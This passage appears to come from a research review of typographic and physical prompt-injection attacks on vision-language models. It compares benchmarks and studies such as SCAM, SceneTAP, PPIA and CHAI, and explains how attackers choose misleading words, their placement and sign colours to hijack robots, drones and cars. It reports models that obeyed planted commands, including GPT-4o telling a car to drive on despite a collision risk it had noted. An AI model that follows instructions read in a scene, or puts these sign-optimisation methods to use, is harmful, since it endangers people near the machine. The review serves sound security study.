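| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

On SCAM, these models do much better than their predecessors. GPT-4o mini (2024) was correct on 84.68% of the handwritten notes, and GPT-4.1 mini (2025) on 99.1%. A LLaVA-1.6 model scored 58.43%, and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, which is similar in size, scored 92.9%. The prompts may have differed, so the exact gains are uncertain, but a change of wording is unlikely to explain gains this large. InternVL3.5-8B is the most recent of the four models and the least accurate.

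That progress looks smaller on the two harder sets. GPT-4.1 mini made almost no errors on SCAM but failed on nearly half of SELF. Some of those failures would have happened without any attack, because the questions are also harder. On 600 pictures drawn equally from the three sets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B averaged 88.92% accuracy on clean pictures and 57.08% on attacked ones, so the misleading text accounts for most of the errors on attacked pictures. SCAM is now too easy to distinguish between the better models, and a high score on it mostly means that a model can resist a randomly chosen word.

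*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested 30 open models on the SCAM photographs, including nine small models released in 2026. It asked two yes-or-no questions about each picture, one about whether the object was there and one about whether the thing named on the note was there, instead of making the model choose between the two names. A model could therefore correctly confirm that a clock was there and still wrongly report a taxi. The lowest error rate was 11.5%, for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from 2025. None of the nine 2026 models did better, but because they are all small, their results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

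Mohammad and Younis also showed that a model's susceptibility to false labels carries over between sets of photographs. They pasted a word naming an absent object onto 100 unrelated pictures and measured how much more often each model reported that object than when the pasted word was true. That increase predicted which models SCAM's real notes would mislead, with a rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.76 across all 30 models and 0.93 across the nine from 2026.

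How easily a model was misled on yes-or-no questions did not predict how easily it was misled when asked to name an object freely (correlation −0.02). When the pasted text denied that a visible object was there, instead of naming an absent one, the ranking of models partly reversed (correlation −0.50), so a model that resists one kind of false text can still be vulnerable to another.

Qwen3-VL-8B had the lowest error rate on the SCAM photographs, yet it was the most easily swayed of the six models in Shalankin's rating experiment. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) tested models on videos with one of the wrong answer options written across the frames. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a standard set of video questions fell from 42.7% to 7.1%, far below what random guessing would give. The largest model in the family, with 235 billion parameters, lost 41.8 points, so a bigger language model did not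 help here. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any closed model tested on SCAM, fell from 74.1% to 58.8%.

Text also has more influence when it is normally good evidence. People often use signs to work out where a photograph was taken, and *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tested two models on location photographs with false text added. When the models had to name the country, the text determined the answer in 56.8% of cases for GPT-4o mini and 37.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini lost only 14.7 points on SCAM. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, GPT-4o mini noticed a conflict in just 13.9% of the altered pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 35.2%.

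Writing a misleading word on an image still works in some conditions. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written over it. When asked to name the animal, six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, in both English and Chinese. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times in English and never in Chinese. This result comes from a single picture, and a sparse drawing provides less visual evidence against the word than a photograph does.

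No published test appears to have used SCAM's two-way choice on the leading models of 2026. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 describe models that their developers have since replaced, so they should not be used to judge current ones. Newer models tend to lose less accuracy to simple false names, with some exceptions. The available tests don't show a comparable improvement for misleading text that fits the question.

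### Two readable texts in one image

In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (September 2026) tested more recent closed models on a related problem, images that contain two texts at once. They made 300 images with Decoy Font, a typeface designed to mislead AI models while people can still read the hidden message. At each position, thin, sharp outlines form one letter and soft shading forms another. One image reads "SORRY ROBOT" in outline and "HAPPY HUMAN" in shading.

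Ten people typed out what they could read, with two people covering each fifth of the images. They had no time limit and could view the screen from any distance. Six models did the same task: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model received a plain prompt to report all the text in the image and a guided prompt explaining that there were two layers and how to look for each. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the whole text, apart from differences such as capitalization and extra spaces.

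| Reader | Outlined text, 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six models, plain prompt | 80.3–98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7–100% |
| Six models, guided prompt | 94.0–99.7% | 0–1.0% | 0% | 95.0–100% |

At the larger size, people read both texts in 96.0% of the images, while the models read the outlined text and almost never the shaded one. The guided prompt led several models to report a second text, but that text was usually wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from reporting an average of 1.09 texts per image to 1.99, but never got a shaded text fully right. Sometimes a model found a few of the shaded letters and filled in the rest with plausible ones. More often, its second text was unrelated to the real one.

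Shrinking the images removed the thin outlines, and all six models then read the shaded text about as well as people did. The models can therefore read shaded letters, but they fail when sharp outlines are also present. A system that examined each image at two sizes could probably read both texts.

The models in this experiment only had to transcribe text from images that show no object, so it did not measure the effect of false labels. It is relevant to typographic attacks because people who check a sign may assume that a model reads what they read. With these images, a person could notice the shaded message while a model reports only the outlined one. The effect of size suggests that, as a camera approaches such a sign, a model might read the shaded text from far away and the outlined text close up. İncidelen and colleagues used digital images in a single style, so nobody yet knows whether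 a printed sign would have the same effect.

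## How are the words and their place in the scene chosen without gradients?

Without computing a gradient, an attacker can pick a wrong word at random, ask a vision-language model to suggest one, measure which word lies closest to a photograph of the scene, or have a language model plan both the text and its position. In published tests, more preparation usually made the text more effective, but researchers measured most of the gains on digital images. Printed text also has to be legible to the camera, and it loses most of its effect at a distance, at a steep angle or in a badly blurred picture.

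### Choosing the word

The simplest choice is the name of a random wrong category. Azuma and Matsui (2023) tested this on ten standard image datasets, including pets, cars and food, in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*. A program wrote a wrong category name on each picture in a random colour, size and position. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.55% to 34.59%. The attacker has to guess which categories the model will choose between, but needs no access to the model.

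Random words also work on physical objects. Across three sets of photographs of objects with real labels attached, including RTA-100, CLIP was correct 46.82% of the time. CLIP chose from different lists of names in the digital tests, so this result doesn't show that real labels are weaker than digital ones. Azuma and Matsui did not report CLIP's accuracy on the same objects without labels.

A random word is often implausible, and a model that recognises a golden retriever may disregard the name of a breed that looks nothing like it. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) therefore asked LLaVA-1.5 which wrong category looked most like the right one. In a second version, they asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, for a wrong category and a sentence that made it sound credible. They put the text in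 white margins above and below the picture so that it covered none of the picture itself. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on five collections.

| Target model | No text | Random wrong name | Similar name from LLaVA-1.5 | Name and sentence from GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 50.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 22.2% | 14.9% |
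| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |

For each picture, the model chose between the right name and all the wrong names that the different methods had produced. The options were the same for every method, so the differences in accuracy come from the text in the image. GPT-4V's accuracy fell by 6.7 points with a random name and by 40.9 points with its own suggestion. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell little under any method, probably because it reads text in images poorly.

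For GPT-4V, it mattered whether the sentence fitted the picture. Adding a sentence written for another picture misled GPT-4V barely more than the wrong name alone, though it did make the other three models easier to mislead. GPT-4V's accuracy was 58.1% when a language model wrote the name and sentence without seeing the picture, compared with 31.8% when it saw the picture.

The target model did not have to write the attacks that Qraitem and colleagues call self-generated. LLaVA-1.5's suggestions misled GPT-4V, and GPT-4V's suggestions misled the other three models. An attacker therefore needs a picture of the object and access to some capable model. Qraitem and colleagues did not print any of the attack texts, and all four models are now several generations old.

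An attacker can also use CLIP to choose a plausible wrong name without generating text. When Qraitem and colleagues used the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 to look up the most similar category, GPT-4V's accuracy fell to 38.9%, lower than with the name that LLaVA-1.5 suggested. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) computed the cosine similarity between a picture's vector and the vectors of 579 one-word category names, then used the most similar wrong name.

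Choosing a word related to the picture helps because its label needs a smaller increase in similarity to overtake the right one. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the right label, 0.28 to a related label and 0.15 to an unrelated one. If writing a label on the picture raises its similarity by 0.05, the related label reaches 0.33 and wins, while the unrelated one reaches only 0.20. In Wang and colleagues' tests, success did rise with the similarity between word and picture, both for words that were generally effective and for words that were generally weak.

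Their main experiment also limited each of the 579 words to one of 579 pictures, because someone checking a stream of images might notice a repeated word. Choosing words by similarity improved the success rate by 21% over random choice. Assigning the generally strongest words to the pictures that CLIP recognised most confidently did about as well as random choice. The match between the word and the picture therefore mattered more than the word's average strength. When each word could appear up to ten times, choosing by strength improved more than choosing by similarity, but similarity still gave the higher success rate.

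Concepts that are similar according to the model do not always seem similar to a person. For a picture of a dragonfly, the method chose the name of a butterfly, which a person might also have thought of, but for a pizza it chose the name of a snake. Finding less obvious words like the snake's name requires vectors from a CLIP-style model, but no gradients.

Wang and colleagues also tested the words on InstructBLIP, which they had not used to choose them. When the model chose between two options, its accuracy fell from 62% to 49% with random words and from 63% to 39% with similar ones. Without text, accuracy was almost the same for both sets of options, so the similar words were not just harder alternatives. But this is a weak test of transfer because InstructBLIP's image encoder resembles CLIP's, and even without text the model was not far above chance. All the text in these experiments was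 added digitally.

### Fitting the text to the question and the scene

A word that resembles the object can be useless if the user asks about something else. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 100 pictures and questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly, with four kinds of word written in the centre of each picture. For a question about what someone has on their wrist, "bracelet" is a possible answer and is related to the scene. "Tattoo" is a possible answer but unrelated to the scene, "bench" is related to the scene but not a possible answer, and "Jessica" meets neither condition. Words that met both conditions misled the model most often, and words that met neither misled it least.

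The word's position also had an effect. The researchers moved a word across a fine grid in two pictures and recorded how strongly LLaVA-1.5 preferred the wrong answer at each point. The preference was strongest when the word was near the object in question, such as the towel whose colour the model had to name. Two pictures are too few for a general rule, but the result explains why SceneTAP uses a language model to choose both the words and where to put them.

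The planner, GPT-4o, receives the picture, the question, the right answer and a map that divides the picture into numbered regions. It proposes a short wrong answer, selects a region for it and reviews the plan, for instance to avoid writing on water or on a face. An image generator then paints the text into the picture. The attacker doesn't need to query the target model, but must know what the user will ask.

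Cao and colleagues compared SceneTAP with plain text in the centre or margin of the picture. Their success rate appears to count every wrong answer, since it averaged 15.8% for GPT-4o with no text. Text in the margin raised it to 19.1%, text in the centre to 23.4% and SceneTAP to 33.8%. SceneTAP added 18 points to GPT-4o's normal error rate, about ten more than centred text did.

The increase in errors depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-4o's error rate rose only from 0.2% to 7.8% when it chose between two object names, but from 6.6% to 39.0% on commonsense questions and from 47.1% to 73.4% on questions about driving scenes. On questions without listed options, centred text raised the average error rate of four models only from 47.2% to 47.9%, while SceneTAP raised it to 62.1%. In tests with LLaVA on these questions, planning the words and planning their position both helped.

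SceneTAP's planning did not always beat simply centring the text. When LLaVA had to name objects, centred text produced an error rate of 43.8%, compared with 39.4% for SceneTAP. Cao and colleagues point out that centred text often covers important parts of the object, so some of its effect may come from hiding those parts.

SceneTAP also aims to make the text look natural, and painting it into the scene slightly increased its effect on LLaVA. However, GPT-4o, which also planned the attacks, gave them average naturalness scores of only 4.7 to 6.1 out of 10 on the different sets. Cao and colleagues did not measure whether passers-by would overlook the text. They printed the text for four scenes, photographed it in place and showed that it could still mislead models, but four chosen cases do not establish how often printed text works.

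A well-placed word can be effective without a planner. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put plain stickers in a simulated home, each bearing the name of the object that a robot had to fetch. The robot picked up something else in 40 of 59 trials. They placed each sticker on the robot's expected route, facing the robot and closer to its starting point than the real object. They did not optimise the wording or lettering, unlike CHAI, an attack on drones and ground vehicles that optimises both. They had also added CLIP to the robot's software, because its original object detector was not vulnerable to text.

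### Preparing a command for an unknown question

A person who puts up a sign usually cannot know what users will ask. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced PPIA, an attack that does not require knowing the question. Instead of a false label, the sign gives a command telling the model to output a particular word regardless of its task. The attacker prepares everything on other models and never queries the deployed system.

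PPIA assumes the attacker knows the system's name. In a small trial, the researchers gave four chatbots a name and showed them pictures containing a command. All four obeyed when the command used their name, and none did when it used a different one. When the command used no name, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed, while Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, kept to the original task. In the main experiments, the researchers gave every model the same name and used it in the commands. A product's public name may be easy to find, but an operator could give the model a private one in the system prompt.

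To choose the wording, a language model first writes a large set of candidates. A program pastes each one into pictures of the environment at random positions, sizes and angles, and an open model, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, tries to read it. The score for a text P is

L(P) = (1/K) Σ_j Σ_b −log p_j(x_b),

where K is the number of test pictures, x_b is the b-th token of the text, and p_j(x_b) is the probability that the reading model gives that token in picture j. A lower score is better. If the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 90%, the score is about 1.05, whereas at 50% it is about 6.9.

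This score measures only whether a model can read the text, so it doesn't show whether the model will obey. It also tends to favour short texts, because each extra token adds to the sum. Even so, among 100 candidate commands tested on ten models, those with lower scores generally succeeded more often. In a physical trial with three commands in the same place, the one with the lowest score worked best and the one with the highest score never worked.

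PPIA chooses the position using CLIP as a stand-in for the unknown target model. It averages the last-layer attention from CLIP's summary token to each part of the image over a sequence of video frames. It then selects the area with the most attention among those the attacker can reach and may lawfully use. When Ling and colleagues put the same object in three positions in a real scene, the success rate rose from 70% to 82% and then 87% as attention increased. Position therefore mattered, but much less than whether the command was legible.

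The main tests covered ten models in two simulators, one of a city and one of building interiors. In each simulator, the models answered questions, planned tasks and gave directions, so each model has six results. Ling and colleagues then tested six of the models on a small ground vehicle, which sent camera images to a server and received navigation commands in return. It drove in an office, on one floor of a building and outdoors.

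| Model | Range of six simulated results | Navigation on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88–98% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72–98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20–96% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56–98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16–35% | – |
| Gemini 1 Pro, version 002 | 97–98% | 98% |
| Gemini 1 Pro, latest version | 80–98% | – |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88–98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 64–92% | 80% |
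| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 44–79% | – |

Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model that resisted throughout. Ling and colleagues suspect that it reads text in images less well than the others, so its low attack success rates may not mean that it can recognise and reject a command. Against GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded least often on questions about the city, at 20%, compared with 92% for planning and 95% for navigation in the same simulator.

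SceneTAP and the self-generated attack did worse than PPIA on the three models used for comparison. They also lost much of their effect when the user's question changed, as one would expect of text that supplies a wrong answer to one question. Against GPT-4o, commands succeeded 95% of the time in English and 87–88% in Chinese, French and Spanish. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 98% in English to between 19% and 24% in the other three languages.

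These rates overstate how often a model was misled. Ling and colleagues count a trial as a success if the target word appears anywhere in the reply, so a model that quoted the sign but declined to follow it would still count. An ordinary reply might also contain the word, especially if it is "stop", their example and one of the vehicle's permitted actions. Their tables include no rates for the same scenes without the text, so readers can't subtract the replies that would have contained the word anyway. The ten models are also from the 2024 generation.

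### Where readable text stops working

The vehicle tests reveal more about the attack's limits because they use the same lenient measure for every condition. The table shows how success changed with distance, viewing angle, blur and light.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 81–99% |
| 3 m away | 82% | 50–89% |
| 5 m away | 36% | 5–36% |
| Seen from the front | 93% | 67–99% |
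| Seen at 45° | 69% | 53–82% |
| Seen at 60° | 12% | 3–31% |
| Clear image | 93% | 67–99% |
| Moderate blur | 78% | 64–82% |
| Strong blur | 30% | 25–55% |
| Daytime | 98% | 61–100% |
| Night | 95% | 55–97% |

Ling and colleagues write that PPIA "remains highly robust to variations in viewpoint" in the real world. Their figures support this up to 20 degrees, where no model's success rate fell by more than three points. At 60 degrees, the attack succeeded in less than a third of trials on every model. Success rates at that angle were much higher in the simulator, at 61% and 76% for GPT-4o in its two environments.

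At 5 m, each letter appears about a fifth as wide and tall in the image as at 1 m. A sign seen at 60 degrees keeps its height but appears half as wide. Turning a sign to 60 degrees at 2 m therefore shrinks the letters less than moving it to 4 m, which halves both dimensions. Yet GPT-4o's success rate was 12% at 60 degrees and 70% at 4 m. Unless the vehicle was much further away during the angle tests, the squeezed shape of the letters must have caused much of the difference.

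People coped better with such distortions. Ten volunteers rated the text's legibility from 1 to 5 and gave it a 3 at 60 degrees. In the simulators, they gave a 5 to text tilted sideways by 45 degrees, although the tilt lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 92% to 43% in the city. A sign that a person can read easily may therefore have little effect on a model. The blur in the vehicle tests came from the ground. Smooth floors gave clear images, brick and stone gave moderate blur, and uneven grass gave strong blur.

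The researchers also varied size directly in the simulators. In the city, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, 84% at 5% and 8% at 3%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success fell from 72% at the largest size to 22% when the object filled 9% of the image and to zero at 5%, even though the volunteers still gave the text a legibility score of 4. Larger text generally does more damage, as it did in SCAM, but there is no single size at which text stops working. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found that commands in digital images succeeded least in very small type, that their success rate levelled off once the type was readable, and that heavy blur made them less effective.

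A low success rate at 5 m gives a moving machine only limited protection because, as Ling and colleagues note, the text becomes larger and clearer as a vehicle drives towards it. The 36% for GPT-4o applies only to images taken at 5 m and doesn't measure the chance of passing the sign without an error. A stationary camera, or one that only passes the sign at an angle, gives the attacker fewer good views.

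Success also varied by surface in ways that size and angle do not explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the command in 98% of trials when the command was on a paper bag or a screen, 60% on a book and 43% on a poster. Llama 3.2 followed it in 60% of trials on the bag and 5% on the screen. GPT-4o's rates ranged from 85% to 98%, so Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as applicable to different surfaces fits GPT-4o better than the other two models.

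### How the measure and the task change the result

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), a study of smart glasses, found much lower success rates. The researchers printed commands, placed them indoors and took more than 200 photographs with Meta glasses. They tested twelve models against attacks with six aims, such as making a model give the wrong exit direction, overlook stairs or describe a person negatively. The attacker knows the type of scene but not the exact question. A language model wrote candidate texts to suit each scene, and the researchers kept those that worked best in trials on digital images. Texts that scored lower in those trials were less effective across the models.

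Li and colleagues used a stricter measure. GPT-5.2 judged whether the reply achieved the aim, and a wrong exit direction counted as a success only if the target model gave it without attributing it to the text. At 1 m, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 26% of the time, compared with 93% for PPIA. At 2.5 m, it never succeeded, whereas PPIA succeeded 82% of the time even at 3 m.

The measure probably accounts for part of this gap, but PPIA addressed the model by name and needed it to output only one word, and the two teams used different cameras and printed materials. The glasses results also rest on few photographs. The reported rates are consistent with about 40 photographs at each distance, so GPT-4o's 26% corresponds to roughly 11 successes.

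Distance had the clearest effect. Averaged over the twelve models, attack success fell from 27% at 1 m to 13% at 2.5 m. Dim light lowered it from 22% to 20%, and a 45-degree view from 22% to 19%. Text near the top of the scene succeeded about 28% of the time and text near the bottom about 23%, though there were only around 14 photographs for each position.

Newer models were not always safer. At 1 m, the attack succeeded 12% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41% on Gemini 3 Flash. The highest success rate was 67%, on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, compared with 7% on the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally more susceptible, so stronger reasoning did not reliably help a model reject a command in the scene.

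The average over six aims also hides large differences between tasks. In bright photographs taken within 2 m, the text made GPT-4o misjudge a hazard 62% of the time but never made it give the wrong exit direction. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash never succeeded for hazard judgements but succeeded 54% of the time for exit directions. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the attacker's answer every time on both tasks.

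## What happens when a robot, drone or car acts on the text it reads?

A false label causes a machine to misidentify what is in the scene, so it may carry out a sensible plan on the wrong object. A command written on a sign influences which action the machine chooses, even when the model has described the scene correctly. Researchers have made both attacks work against robots, drones and small vehicles, though mostly in simulators and on photographs. None of the studies tested a machine in commercial use.

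A robot sent to fetch a cup can deliver a bottle if a sticker reading "cup" makes it record the bottle as a cup, even when every later step works as designed. A car that correctly reports pedestrians ahead but obeys a sign's instruction to drive on has made a different mistake. The error was in deciding what to do, so a better object detector would not have helped.

### Early tests on driving questions

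In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested false answers written into pictures of traffic. They gave a language model a question about a scene and the correct answer, asked it for a wrong answer, and used a program to insert that answer into the picture. With only a false count in the picture, four open models asked to count things in simulated street scenes still gave their original count in 39% to 49% of cases. When the text also contained false answers to other questions about the scene, they did so in only 1% to 4% of cases. One text can therefore interfere with several questions at once.

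The models also gave dangerous driving advice. In one example, Qwen-VL recommended a potentially fatal action, then discussed the danger and reconsidered. The attacker had to know the question and its correct answer, and no vehicle acted on the advice. Chung and colleagues describe their physical examples as "semi-realistic" and warn that the unpredictability of real traffic could make such attacks much less consistent.

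### How a false label persists in a robot's map

Iranmanesh and Liu used stickers to make a simulated household robot store a false label for an object. In the robot's software, HomeRobot, a detector called DETIC outlined and named each object. A CLIP model that the researchers had added then compared a cropped picture of each object with the name of the object the user wanted. If the similarity was above 0.28, CLIP's answer replaced DETIC's. Without stickers, the wanted object scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker bearing the wanted object's name could score high enough to be mistaken for the object.

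The robot then stored the result in a three-dimensional map of 5-centimetre cells, each labelled with its contents. Its planner used this map instead of running CLIP again. In several trials, the robot read the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back to pick it up. The sticker was in view at that moment, but the robot relied on the stored label without checking it, so one misreading was enough to determine the rest of the task.

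The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In seven of those 40, the robot delivered the wrong item. In the other 33, it carried the wrong item to the destination but failed to put it down, as had happened with the right item before the attack. In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, the sticker never scored above the threshold, which the researchers attribute to poor viewing angles, obstructions and badly framed crops.

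Those 59 trials came from a set of 1,199 tasks. Without any sticker, the robot completed only 10, failed at the final placement in another 49, and never found the object in 860. Iranmanesh and Liu kept only the 59 tasks in which the robot could at least fetch the right object and carry it to its destination, so they could attribute a wrong choice to the sticker. The 67.8% is therefore a rate for tasks the robot could mostly do, and is little evidence about the other 95%.

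The simulation also made the wrong pick easier than it might be in a real home. In 37 of the 40 successes, the robot picked up the sticker itself, which a real gripper might fail to lift off a table. The simulator checked only that the robot was close enough and did not model contact between the gripper and the object. In the other three successes, the robot picked up a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker.

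The original HomeRobot does not use CLIP, so the result applies to a type of design and not to the original robot. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that the design is representative because other research robots identify objects with CLIP or similar models. They also misled one of these, a navigation system called EmbCLIP, but give no success rate for it.

### How CHAI searches for a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies machines that use a generative vision-language model to decide what to do next. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. The attacker can put a sign or a screen where the camera will see it, but cannot touch the machine or its software. The attack doesn't need the model's weights, but it assumes that the attacker knows the task and the system prompt, has pictures of similar scenes and can query the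 target model. The slides presented with the paper (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) assume slightly less, requiring knowledge of the prompt or the task rather than both. Either way, the attacker needs much more than control of the scene, and more than Ling and colleagues assumed when they prepared commands entirely on other models.

One example shows why queries help. A driving system using GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians even though someone was holding a sign that told it to go. A second wording also failed, but changing only the colours of that sign made the system decide to drive on.

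CHAI looks for one sign that works on many pictures, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. It tries to maximise

Σ_i 1[ f(p, g(I_i, π)) = y_i ],

where I_i is the i-th picture, π is the sign's text and colours, g adds the sign to the picture, p is the system prompt, f is the model's answer and y_i is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so a sign that works on 15 of 20 pictures scores 15.

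In the first stage, a language model reads a description of the task, the target's prompt and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short phrase. The program adds the phrase to the pictures in high-contrast colours and records how often the target gives the answer the attacker wants. It sends this result back to the language model, which proposes another phrase. This process produces a dictionary of up to ten phrases.

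The second stage chooses a phrase and its colours together. In the landing and driving tasks, six numbers from 0 to 255 set the colours of the letters and background, which gives about 280 trillion combinations for each phrase. CHAI searches this space with the cross-entropy method. It starts by sampling signs evenly from the whole space, tests them, keeps the best and makes similar signs more likely in the next round. Suppose ten phrases each start with a 10% chance of selection. If 12 of the 20 best signs in the first round share a phrase, its chance rises to 60%. Over several rounds, the sampling concentrates on the combinations that work. The method could also vary font, size and position, but the researchers searched only over text and colour to limit the number of queries.

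### Drone landing, driving and vehicle search

Burbano and colleagues tested CHAI on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, an open model, in three tasks. In the first, a drone must make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. The second uses DriveLM, a driving system that prompts a model with a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. The third uses CloudTrack, a system for finding objects from a drone. A detector picks out the cars in view, and the model checks whether any of them is the police car the user is looking for, while the attacker puts text on a civilian car.

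The landing and driving attacks are sign commands because their text gives an instruction or states that a roof is safe. Despite CHAI's name, the vehicle-search attack is a false label because its text identifies a civilian car as a police car. The system then follows the mislabeled car, as it would the police car it was asked to find.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. The seen pictures are those on which CHAI prepared its signs.

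| Task and model | Unseen pictures, no sign | Seen pictures, CHAI sign | Unseen pictures, CHAI sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.75% | 71.38% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.08% | 81.78% | 81.92% |
| Vehicle search, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.00% | 91.00% |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 21.88% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.08% | 54.74% | 51.25% |
| Vehicle search, InternVL | 15.00% | 92.50% | 66.50% |

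The signs worked almost equally well against GPT-4o on seen and unseen pictures. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so its results are harder to interpret. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of such answers on unseen pictures by only 18 points, and each figure has a reported uncertainty of about 15 points, so the ranges overlap. Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

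Preparing a separate sign for each picture raised the attack's success rate for drone landing with GPT-4o to 84.35%, but those signs succeeded on only 48.44% of unseen pictures. An attacker who doesn't know the exact camera view therefore does better with a sign that works moderately well on many views.

CHAI also did better than SceneTAP, which plans text to suit a particular picture. On seen pictures with GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded 6.25% of the time in the landing task and 77.00% in the vehicle search. But SceneTAP doesn't test its text on the target and revise it, so part of CHAI's advantage may come from the extra queries.

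The researchers also applied a rain filter to the unseen pictures. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91% to 80% for vehicle search. Against InternVL, it rose by about ten points in both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make a sign easier to read, so differences of this size may be due to chance. In individual driving examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, as did a sign placed in a scene that already had a real stop sign. Burbano and colleagues give no success rates for these examples.

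Most of these tests used still pictures, but the researchers also ran the landing task as a simulated flight, in which the drone's view changed as it moved. Without the attack, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the other roof, which was covered in debris, had a sign on it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. One of the model's explanations described the clear roof as appearing empty but lacking any explicit indication of safety, so the missing sign counted against that roof.

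### The printed-sign test

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robotic car in a university hallway. They parked a second vehicle directly ahead, so the right command was to stop. They prepared signs on photographs of similar situations, then printed the signs and placed them on the vehicle ahead or to one side. They took new photographs from the car's camera, varying the lighting and the positions of the vehicle and the sign.

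| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

These percentages measure how often the model told the car to proceed. The researchers define success as a command that makes the car move forward and collide, but they describe the evaluation as a set of photographs and do not report a number of collisions. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the sign instead of replacing it with a harmless one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the words from that of adding an object to the scene. The words are still the most likely cause of such a large increase.

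GPT-4o can describe a scene correctly and still follow a sign that leads it into danger. In one trial, it reported a robotic vehicle with a sign on it and noted that the car could collide with something if it moved forward. It then took the sign to suggest that moving forward was safe, and told the car to proceed. In a driving example, GPT-4o initially braked to avoid pedestrians and other vehicles. With a sign in view, it chose to turn left into the path of pedestrians it had already identified, and explained that this followed the traffic signals. In both cases GPT-4o had the information it needed to stop, although a model's explanation is not a reliable record of what caused its answer.

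### How cheap is an effective sign?

A sign is cheap to print, but finding one that works may take many queries. Burbano and colleagues measured what each part of the search contributes. In one version, they searched only for colours, using either a word from SceneTAP or a random phrase from their own dictionary. In another, they used the dictionary's phrases in plain colours such as black and white.

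| Task and model | Colour search only | Dictionary phrases, plain colours | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 6.30% | 25.50% | 72.75% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 58.33% | 66.15% | 84.23% |
| Vehicle search, GPT-4o | 0% | 86.54% | 92.00% |
| Drone landing, InternVL | 26.00% | 58.75% | 66.43% |
| Driving, InternVL | 43.13% | 50.62% | 55.21% |
| Vehicle search, InternVL | 40.52% | 84.85% | 92.50% |

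The driving figures differ from the earlier ones because they include only cases in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed.

The wording usually mattered more than the colours, and in the vehicle search a suitable text in plain colours was almost as effective as the full search. The main exception was drone landing with GPT-4o, where signs in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.75% after the full search. Colour may not explain the whole gap, because the plain-colour test used every phrase in the dictionary, while the full search could use the best one.

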